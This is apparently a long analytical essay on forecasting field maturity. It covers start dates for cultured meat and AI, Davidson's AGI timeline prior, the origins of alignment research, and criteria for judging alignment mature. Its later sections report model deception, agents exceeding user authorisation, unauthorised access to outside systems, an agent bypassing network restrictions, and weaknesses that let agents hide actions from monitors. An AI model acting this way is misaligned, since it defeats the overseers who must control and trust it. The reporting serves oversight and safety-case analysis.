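Defensible choices of dates can therefore imply either that AI matured instantly or that it has been immature for 83 years. The maturation time comes out as zero when the Dartmouth workshop is treated as both the founding event and the moment the field became self-sustaining. Nobody would publish a value of zero, but a value of two years for quantum computing looks like a real result. It comes from nearly the same mistake, because Shor's method both gave the field its framework and brought in the government money that sustained it.

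### Starting cultured meat in 2005

Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields include one start date that is especially easy to challenge. They start cultured meat, their slowest field, in the 1950s with Willem van Eelen. Kinniment's notes contain several later events that could replace it:

- Around 1970 Jacob Shapira wrote for NASA about ways of synthesising food for astronauts and mentioned growing it from cells. Kinniment found no sign that any practical work followed.
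- Around 1995 NASA began paying for experiments, and by 2002 a team had turned goldfish cells into edible fillets.
- In 2005 Jason Matheny, who was not a tissue scientist but cared about animal welfare, published a roadmap to large-scale production with a group of tissue engineers. Kinniment describes it as the first peer-reviewed literature on the subject.

The field became self-sustaining in 2013 in every version of the calculation. The times for the other seven successes stay at 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26 years.

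| Cultured meat starts in | Its maturation time | Mean of the eight successes | Median of the eight successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 63 years | 23.5 years | 18 years |
| 1970 | 43 years | 21.0 years | 18 years |
| 1995 | 18 years | 17.9 years | 17.5 years |
| 2005 | 8 years | 16.6 years | 16.5 years |

Moving one start date from 1950 to 2005 takes almost seven years off the mean and a year and a half off the median.

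Each year removed from one field lowers the mean of the eight fields by an eighth of a year, so changing cultured meat from 63 years to 8 lowers it by 55 / 8 = 6.9 years. The median is halfway between the fourth and fifth values, so it changes only if one of those two changes. With cultured meat at 63 years, they are 17 and 19, and the median is 18. At 43 years, cultured meat is still the slowest field, so the median stays the same. At 8 years, it becomes the second fastest, the middle values become 16 and 17, and the median falls to 16.5.

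One wrong date can't move this median far. Changing any one of the eight times to any other number would leave the median between 16.5 and 22.5 years, but could raise the mean without limit. The median's stability is useful here because cultured meat, whose start is vague, accounts for a third of the 188 years in the total.

Taking the median doesn't help when all the dates move in the same direction. Among the four fields in the first table, the median time to become self-sustaining is 18.5 years from the early starts and 3 years from the late ones. A forecaster who habitually prefers late founding events would make that error in every field, and taking the median would not reduce it. A funder also can't learn from the median how long the slowest fields take, which is a reason to publish the whole list.

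The new date puts cultured meat at 8 years and lowers the age at which half the fields have matured from 19 to 17. The two unfinished fields are now the oldest in the sample, so the survival curve stops at 20% instead of falling to zero. The 31-year average depended on that one start date and can no longer be calculated.

2005 is not necessarily the right start. It doesn't follow the origin-year rule that Snodin and Kinniment applied to every field, because other people had already grown edible fish by then, and two artists had served frog "steak" at an exhibition in France in 2003. Anyone who prefers to date a field from its first influential paper should do so for every field. For genetic circuits, that would mean starting from the two *Nature* papers of 2000, and the five years would shrink to zero because the field also became self-sustaining that year.

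The case for 2005 is that van Eelen's technical contribution may have been small. Kinniment isn't sure that he advanced the science much. But his decades of lobbying made Dutch scientists and officials aware of the idea, which apparently helped Matheny persuade the Dutch government to put two million euros into research in 2004. Van Eelen therefore has a claim if the test of a founding is whether it changed what other people did. The 2005 date is best used to check how much the dispute matters, and switching to it changes the median very little.

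### Davidson's test of the starting date

Forecasters can also use a formula to study the effect of a start date. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, built one to estimate when anyone would develop AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He used little more than the amount of effort since the field began and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. He deliberately ignored how AI works and how far it had come.

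The method treats each year as a trial that could produce AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. The forecaster picks a first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year, and writes it as 1/X. Each failed year lowers the estimate because it is evidence that the problem is hard. The estimate falls more slowly with more virtual successes, a number that expresses how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. Davidson mostly used one virtual success. In an example with X = 100 from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the estimate for the next year after 100 failures is 1/200 with one virtual success and 1/110 with ten.

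With one virtual success, the chance of success in the year after *n* failures is 1/(X + n). To find the chance over the next *m* years, a forecaster first multiplies the chances of failing in each of them:

(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … × (X + n + m − 2)/(X + n + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, leaving (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1). The chance of succeeding at some point in the *m* years is 1 minus that:

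m / (X − 1 + n + m)

Davidson wanted the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, so *m* is 16. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, 64 years had failed by the end of 2020. With X = 100 the chance is

16 / (99 + 64 + 16) = 16/179 = 9%

Counting from 2000, only 20 years had failed, and the chance is

16 / (99 + 20 + 16) = 16/135 = 12%

Both match Davidson's published results. Moving the start by 44 years changes the forecast by three percentage points.

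The effect of the start date depends on X, as the same calculation with other first-trial probabilities shows.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance by 2036, counting from 1956 | Chance by 2036, counting from 2000 | Later start compared with earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 43% | 2.2 times as high |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 1.5 times |
| 1/100 | 9% | 12% | 1.3 times |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 1.1 times |
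| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | Almost the same |

The top row uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events about which one knows nothing. Davidson rejected it for AGI because it implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success within a year. He favoured first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. (Epoch AI gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.) Within his range, changing the start date multiplies the forecast by 1.3 at most, while changing the first-trial probability multiplies it by six. Davidson concluded that the start date doesn't matter very much once a forecaster has chosen a first-trial probability.

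Davidson's conclusion has two limits. One is that a trial need not be a year. He also counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, which gives more weight to recent decades because the number of researchers has grown so fast. With his highest first-trial probability, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 then raises the chance from 15% to 25%, a much bigger effect than when each trial is a calendar year.

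Extreme start dates do matter. Epoch AI considers someone who argues that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Starting 3,000 years before 2020 with X = 100 would give 16 / (99 + 3,000 + 16), or 0.5%, because the formula would treat a year in the Bronze Age as just as good an opportunity to build AGI as 2019. Davidson dealt with this by giving early years less weight, in proportion to the world's population or economic growth at the time. The same objection applies to any founding event so early that hardly anyone was working on the problem.

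The method produced these percentages in 2021, with data up to 2020, so they are not a current forecast. Updating them would make them less useful. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the formula with X = 100 and a 1956 start gives 10 / (99 + 70 + 10), or 6%, for the ten years left until 2036. The chance falls because six more years have passed without AGI and fewer remain, and the formula does not take into account anything AI systems have learned to do since 2020. Epoch AI lists this failure to consider how close the field is to its goal among the method's main weaknesses.

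### When the start date matters

A disputed start date matters when the uncertainty about it is as long as the time the field is expected to take. In Davidson's formula, a first-trial probability of 1/X implies roughly an even chance of success within X years, so X stands for the expected time. A 44-year difference in the start date barely changes the chance of success if X is 1,000 years. It raises the chance by a third if X is 100 years and more than doubles it if X is two years.

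The rule also works for plain subtraction. The two starts for fusion, 1934 and 1951, are 17 years apart. At least 75 years have passed since the later one without a working power station, more than four times that gap, so fusion looks slow from either date. The two starts for RNA vaccines are 29 years apart, and the first product came 30 years after the later one, so choosing the earlier start roughly doubles the answer. For quantum computing becoming self-sustaining, the uncertainty is 14 years and the shorter estimate is two years, so the longer estimate is eight times the shorter.

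The choice of starting date matters most for young fields, because a few years of doubt are a large share of their age, and for forecasts that define maturity by an early milestone, because the time being measured is short. In either case, a forecaster should calculate from both starting dates and report both results.

### Start, end or sample

Changing one choice at a time in the four fields shows how many years each is worth.

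| Change | Quantum computing | Fusion power | RNA vaccines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start instead of early, same end | 14 years | 17 years | 29 years | 13 years |
| Reliable output instead of self-sustaining, same start | Over 30 years | Over 71 years | 16 years | Over 70 years |

The choice of maturity criterion matters more than the choice of founding date in three of the four fields, and the gap is still growing because none of the three has reliable output yet. RNA vaccines are the exception only because 1961 is a poor founding date. Jacob and Monod were studying how cells use genes and had no vaccine in mind. Apart from cultured meat, none of Snodin and Kinniment's successes took more than 26 years, so their start date for RNA vaccines can't be earlier than 1979. If 1979 is used as the early date, the founding dates are 11 years apart, less than the 16 years between a self-sustaining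 field and a reliable vaccine.

Leaving out any one of the eight successes has little effect on the median, which becomes 17 or 19 years, though the mean ranges from 17.9 to 26.1. Choosing a different kind of field matters far more. If all the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast were possible, their success rates imply an average wait of about 21 years in computing and communication and at least 48 years in other areas. That gap of 27 years or more is about as large as the largest dispute over a start date in the table.

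Davidson's framework also depends on which cases are sampled and what counts as maturity. He chose his first-trial probability by looking at past cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and thought a value above 1/50 would be hard to justify. The 18-year median from Snodin and Kinniment's fields would suggest a value near 1/18. The two don't conflict, because their fields only had to secure their own future, while Davidson's had to achieve what they set out to do. Someone who confused these two meanings of maturity and put 1/18 into his formula would get a 16% chance by 2036 from a 1956 start, almost twice the figure for 1/100.

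The maturity criterion usually has the largest effect on the estimated time from founding to maturity, followed by the kind of field in the sample and then the founding event. The order is different for whether a field will mature at all. Moving a start date can't turn a failure into a success, but adding six failures to Snodin and Kinniment's sample would cut the share of fields that ever mature from 80% to 50%. A forecaster will therefore learn more by searching for failed fields than by settling whether van Eelen began in 1950 or 1955.

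## When AI alignment research began

Possible starting dates for AI alignment research range from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem, to 2017, when researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that developers later used to train chatbots. Between those dates, the field gained an institute, a name, and a paper that turned the problem into experiments for machine-learning researchers.

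### The candidates

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) worried about machines that act faster than people can understand them. A draughts program of the time could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener expected learning machines to direct wars one day, after training on war games. If the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted, such a machine might win on points while destroying the country. Similarly, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than it can sell. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they can't stop in time had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

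Alignment researchers today describe their problem much as Wiener did. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks on how strongly the article overlaps with the forum's discussions of AI risk. But the post comes from a reader who already knew the ideas and then found them in an old paper, as geneticists did with Mendel. Wiener proposed no method or experiment. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, disputed the paper in *Science* the same year, arguing that machines only carry out their programmers' intentions. Wiener wasn't the first to raise the danger, since he credits the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler with predicting that machines might take control of mankind.

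The first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written text, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as its founders and gives its mission as developing "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people. That mission fits the later institute better than the original one, because Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible. His first long work on making one safe, *Creating Friendly AI*, dates from 2001. Under a strict reading of the origin-year rule, which looks for the first deliberate work, the field would therefore start in 2001 instead of 2000.

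The term "alignment" came into use in 2014. According to *When was the term AI alignment coined*, another LessWrong discussion, the first MIRI paper to use it as a term was a research agenda from that year. A contributor to the same discussion recalls that Stuart Russell, the co-author of the AI textbook, suggested it to MIRI before anyone used it publicly. MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's phrase "value alignment" because it thought teaching machines human values was only part of the problem. The name spread slowly. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the forum user davidad traces it from a Russell essay of November 2014 to the opening of the Alignment Forum in July 2018 and the renaming of a Wikipedia article in 2020. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, still preferred "AI control" in 2016. The work was already under way under an older name, so 2014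 is a poor date for its start.

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or switch off its own camera so that it could no longer see any mess. They listed five such problems and suggested experiments on each that researchers could run with existing systems.

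The next year, Christiano and colleagues showed how a machine could learn a goal that nobody had written down. People watched pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and chose the clip they preferred. A second program learned to predict those choices, and the first program trained on the predictions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. Learning from people's preferences was already an established idea, and the advance was getting it to work with deep neural networks (networks with many layers) without requiring too much human time.

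Most of these events match one of the seven kinds of founding event:

| Event | Kind | Age at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's article, 1960 | Early statement of the idea | 66 years |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | First institution | 26 years |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | First deliberate work | 25 years |
| The word "alignment", 2014 | Naming | 12 years |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016 | Founding paper | 10 years |
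| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | First working demonstration | 9 years |

Wiener's article fails the rule that other researchers must take up a founding text within ten years. *Creating Friendly AI* passes only if a handful of people, many connected with Yudkowsky's institute, count as other researchers. "Concrete Problems" passes easily. The defensible interval is therefore 2001 to 2016, about as wide as the one for experimental psychology.

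### When a community formed

Two recent counts of conference papers put the sharpest growth much later than any of these events. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found that AI safety research almost never deals with harm to Black people. A separate project classified papers the same way for three of those conferences, all on machine learning, and included earlier and later years.

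| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share of all papers | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | | | 999, with one conference still to come | 8.3% |

In both counts, the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two projects analyzed many of the same papers and used closely related language models. Neither count can show what happened before 2019, and both leave out the blogs, forums and preprints where much of the early work appeared.

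Earlier data suggest that alignment research began in 2016 or 2017. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which defines AI safety broadly, reports that publications have increased since 2016 and attributes this partly to the spread of deep learning. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a count of forum posts and preprints that grew from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. The forum posts grew much faster than the preprints, and the Alignment Forum opened only in 2018, so some of that growth came from having a new place to publish.

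The number of safety papers depends considerably on how safety is defined. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) count work on robustness and on explaining a model's decisions as safety, while Silva counts only research on highly capable systems. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller label as safety and that Silva also screened, Silva's method classifies 27% as safety and most of the others as general machine learning or work on the reliability of ordinary systems.

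Counting only alignment in the narrow sense gives still smaller numbers. Of Silva's 2,182 confirmed safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 398 are on training models to behave as intended, 113 on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors and 37 on the theory of ideal agents. Together these make up a quarter of the total. The theory of ideal agents, the line of work closest to MIRI's, hardly grew, from about 6 papers in 2020 to about 8 in 2025. If "alignment" means only that kind of research, there has been no boom at these conferences.

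Counting every paper that uses an alignment method can make the field look larger than it is. A keyword search of arXiv for learning from human feedback finds 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, more than all the safety papers Silva found at ten conferences that year. Most of that growth followed ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback and released in November 2022. Many of the newer papers are probably meant to improve products and have little to do with the risks that worried Yudkowsky.

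Headcounts rose more slowly. A 2025 estimate lists 70 technical AI safety organisations, five founded before 2016 and five in 2016. The number of full-time researchers grew by about 21% a year from 2010 and reached roughly 600 in 2025, twice the 2022 figure. Another 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. A reader objected that the method misses academics who work on safety outside the listed organisations. The estimate also counts each organisation from its founding, so it includes DeepMind from 2010 whether or not anyone there was working on safety then.

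Funding grew rapidly between 2015 and 2017. Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant early funder, gave about $1.2 million to technical safety work in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The 2017 total includes a $30 million grant for the general support of OpenAI. Without that grant, it is still twice the 2016 total.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025. They divided alignment research into two branches, safety and ethics, with ethics concentrating on present harms such as bias. They found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one branch. The branches are similar in size among the papers Silva matched, so random mixing would give a figure of around half. On Roytburg and Miller's definition, alignment had not yet become one community by 2025.

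These data are consistent with a small community forming around 2016 and a much larger group joining after 2022. In the count of papers at three conferences, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had such a link, or 16%.

### Opposite effects of an earlier start

Suppose fields take 30 years to mature, the low end of the range that began this discussion. Subtracting alignment's age from 30 gives the years left. Davidson's formula, with one virtual success and X − 1 = 30, gives the chance that a field of age *n* matures in the next ten years:

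10 / (30 + *n* + 10)

This formula gives a new field an even chance of maturing within 30 years, so both methods start from the same estimate. It gives a field that is already *n* years old an even chance of maturing within another 30 + *n* years.

| Start | Years left by subtraction | Chance in the next ten years by the formula | Years until an even chance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | None, 36 years overdue | 10/106 = 9% | 96 |
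| 2000 | 4 | 10/66 = 15% | 56 |
| 2014 | 18 | 10/52 = 19% | 42 |
| 2016 | 20 | 10/50 = 20% | 40 |
| 2017 | 21 | 10/49 = 20% | 39 |

If the field began in 2000 rather than 2016, subtraction cuts the wait for maturity from 20 years to 4, but the formula lowers the chance of maturity from 20% to 15%.

The methods differ in what a year without success implies. Subtraction treats the length of the job as known, so each year that passes brings the end a year closer, whereas the formula treats the difficulty as unknown, so each year without success is evidence that the job is hard. For example, a household still without a kitchen in week eight can relax if its builder always finishes in ten weeks, but should start to worry if it knows nothing about the builder.

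A field with a known, constant chance of maturing falls between these two cases. If that chance is 3% a year, the field has a 26% chance of maturing in the next ten years whether it began in 1960 or 2016. Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields fit none of these cases, since their chance of becoming self-sustaining within ten years was much higher at age 10 than at age 26. On that evidence, alignment would look more likely to mature in the next ten years if it began in 2016.

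Subtraction makes the most sense if a field matures in stages of fairly predictable length, such as the time a new generation needs before it criticises its founders. The count should then start when the recruits arrived, which favours 2016 over 2000. Davidson's formula makes more sense if the obstacle is a problem of unknown difficulty, but it should count only years in which somebody was trying to solve it. Starting from 1960 is a mistake in either method, because subtraction would count 40 years of progress that nobody made, and the formula would count 40 years of failure when hardly anyone was working on alignment.

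The same objection applies more weakly to 2000. If the number of researchers had grown by 21% a year since then, as headcount data suggest it has since 2010, about 86% of the work done since 2000 would fall in the last ten years. Moving the start back from 2016 to 2000 would then make the field 160% older but add only about 17% to the total work. If each person-year is a trial, the two dates give nearly the same forecast. Davidson's own effort-based version behaves differently, because doubling total effort adds the same number of trials whether the field is tiny or large.

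### Which date suits which question

A reasonable date for when people first recognized the problem is 1960, though historians could push it back to 1863, when Butler published his warning. Neither date belongs in a calculation of how long the field took to mature.

A forecaster who uses Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields should date alignment from 2000 or 2001, to be consistent with those fields' origin years. Switching to 2016 for alignment alone would make it look younger than fields with the same history. Machine-learning researchers may object that Yudkowsky's early writing contributed little to their methods, but that would not disqualify it, since van Eelen's technical contribution to cultured meat was probably small too.

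If alignment means a body of experimental research in which researchers build on one another's results, 2016 is the best choice. Other researchers took up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that year, and organisations, publications and funding grew at around the same time. Some of the people who worked on the problem earlier would disagree. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces the word "alignment" to the hard technical problem of building an AI that people can safely trust to act for them, and *Concrete Problems*, which uses a cleaning robot as its example, covers only part of that problem. Ethics researchers could also object, because all the candidate dates come from the history of safety research. If Roytburg and Miller are right to include both safety and ethics, the history of work on fairness and bias needs its own search for a founding event.

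The 2017 experiment is the right starting point for comparing alignment with aviation, because aviation is also dated from a working demonstration, the Wright brothers' first flight. Starting alignment in 2000 would count its 17 years of preparation but not the decades that earlier inventors spent trying to fly.

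## A maturity criterion for AI alignment

A forecaster who has chosen a starting year for alignment research still needs to define maturity. People who argue about whether alignment is mature often agree on the facts but disagree on that definition. One person may cite the chatbots that millions of people use without trouble, while another cites the tests that new models keep failing.

### Five tests for the criterion

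1. Forecasters can fix it before they look at the evidence, leaving no term to interpret afterwards.
2. Outsiders can check whether the field meets it.
3. It gives dates for past fields, so that the forecast can have a base rate.
4. Somebody would decide differently once the field met it, for example by releasing a model or ending a grant.
5. It covers systems more capable than any that researchers have tested.

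The requirement about more capable systems is specific to alignment. An airline flies the same type of aircraft for decades, so past flights are good evidence about future ones. But AI companies replace their models several times a year, and a method that worked on the last model may not work on the next. The requirement also makes a base rate harder to find, because few past fields required their members to vouch for products more capable than any they had examined.

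Four candidates come up most often, and none passes every test.

| Candidate | Fixed in advance | Outsiders can check | Dates past fields | Bears on a decision | Covers more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for funders | No |
| Agreed paradigm | Hardly | Partly | Some | Barely | No |
| Deployed models behave acceptably | Only with a stated failure rate | Partly | Yes | Yes, for current models | No |
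| Independent assessors accept the safety case | Yes, if someone sets the standard of proof first | As far as their access allows | Yes, in regulated industries | Yes | Only if the argument does |

Alignment probably has a self-sustaining community already, since hundreds of people work on it full-time and AI companies need their results to sell products. A funder could reasonably use this criterion to decide whether the field still needs special support, but it wouldn't help a regulator judge whether the next model will behave well.

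Whether alignment has a paradigm is more disputed. Some alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its members haven't agreed on what counts as good work. In one online debate, a commenter said alignment was close to where chemistry was before atomic theory and expected researchers to eventually discard more than 80% of its output. That figure is a guess, and Kuhn's example of electricity suggests that results can outlast theories, since the Leyden jar came from people whose theory of electricity Franklin replaced.

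Research on today's models looks much more settled. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had AI agents look for ways to make other models less sycophantic (less likely to agree with users who are wrong), 98% of the methods they proposed followed the same published technique. This is typical of routine work within a shared framework. But the agreement is about how to reduce a failure that researchers can already measure. It doesn't cover how to show that a much more capable model is trustworthy, which many of the field's founders regard as the real problem. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different parts of alignment.

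Even complete agreement would be a poor criterion for the maturity of AI alignment. Researchers usually recognise a paradigm only after it has become dominant, and one built on today's models could fail on the next generation.

### The case that alignment methods already work

The agents' success against sycophancy was part of a larger study of August 2026, and it is the best evidence for the optimists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took ten common failures, including deception, invented facts and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote up a method before seeing any result, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. The score is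 the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 0.45 / 0.60 = 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean across the three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method that improved all but one of them scored zero.

The agents found a method that worked for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in nearly all of the open-ended conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on every one. Chen and colleagues don't consider this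 a fair comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, while each agent team's figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

Another experiment is more directly relevant to future systems. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model.

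Other results from 2026 point the same way. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that lowered failure rates on sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that took unwanted actions during long tasks inside the company. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and reports that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. An optimist most needs to establish this link between tests and use.

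OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. An optimist can count this as a success, because the tests caught the problem and the company gave up a launch, much as airlines become dependable partly by grounding aircraft.

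### The case that they do not

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the pessimists, because the tests worked but the training didn't. OpenAI had aligned GPT-6 Astra well enough to release it, yet the same staff then produced a successor that was worse in the respects that mattered. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. If so, alignment and usefulness conflicted in a commercial model, and nobody had a method that delivered both on schedule.

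Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation records a substantial decline in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning.

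The August study also has gaps, most of which Chen and colleagues point out. The ten failures already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues name two kinds of work where success is much harder to judge: supervising models that may outperform their supervisors, and getting a model to reveal what it knows. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats the supervision of smarter-than-human models as a separate research area. Other abilities also declined more than "largely preserving" them suggests. The trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost ability missed these drops because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

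The experiment with a stronger successor also covered only a small gap in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint 158. Epoch AI's "AI capabilities progress has sped up" puts the frontier's gain at about 15 points a year, so the two models were less than two months of progress apart.

Developers' own admissions seem to me more telling than any benchmark, so they deserve the most weight. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company describes building evaluations that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that "we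 cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI therefore depends heavily on isolating its models during training.

The evidence supports only the claim that developers can reliably reduce common, measurable failures in models they already have. They can't yet promise how a model will behave on long tasks with real access. Another problem with the criterion "deployed models behave acceptably" is that the standard for "acceptably" can change. OpenAI tightened its requirements after the summer's incidents, so a model that would have counted as acceptable in June might not have in October. Stating a failure rate would fix this, but only for the models that people have tested.

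### Safety cases that independent assessors accept

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since 1992, following a fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. A historian could therefore date the maturity of several fields by the year a regulator first accepted a safety case, much as one can date aviation's by its certificates.

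The criterion also bears on decisions about whether to continue training. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it tested smaller ones and checked its safeguards. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

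An incident at OpenAI had illustrated this difficulty a few days earlier, when the company stopped a training run after a model got round its network restrictions. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, though the run continued for about two and a half hours more. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after strengthening its isolation of the models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Better containment made that decision possible, without anyone having to show that the models were better aligned.

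An accepted safety case can also be wrong. Britain's Ministry of Defence had one for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, and an outside company had advised on it. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. If acceptance is the maturity criterion, a field can meet it because its assessors are lenient.

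What the assessors see limits how strict they can be. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. METR, which tests the abilities and behaviour of AI models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research has the job closest to assessing a safety case. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will check the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

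Critics think assessors' access is too narrow for their assessments to count as independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose the staff it talks to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. One useful protection in Apollo's terms is that if OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo may explain how the removal limits its conclusions.

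The assessors' narrow access matters less than the lack of a verdict. The published scopes have them investigate and report, but none gives them the power to reject a safety case or stop a run. Outside checking is still useful. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outsiders currently can't tell whether an independent assessor has accepted any frontier model's safety case.

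### Failures that nobody can wait for

Aviation engineers learned failure rates from crashes. Each crash was terrible but limited, and investigators could study the wreckage afterward. Alignment researchers worry most about failures of systems that don't exist yet, and some of those failures might be too large to allow a second attempt. For a few other extreme risks, such as an asteroid impact, settled physics can replace experiments. AI has no comparable theory, so researchers must extrapolate from weaker AI systems, and how far they can do so is in dispute.

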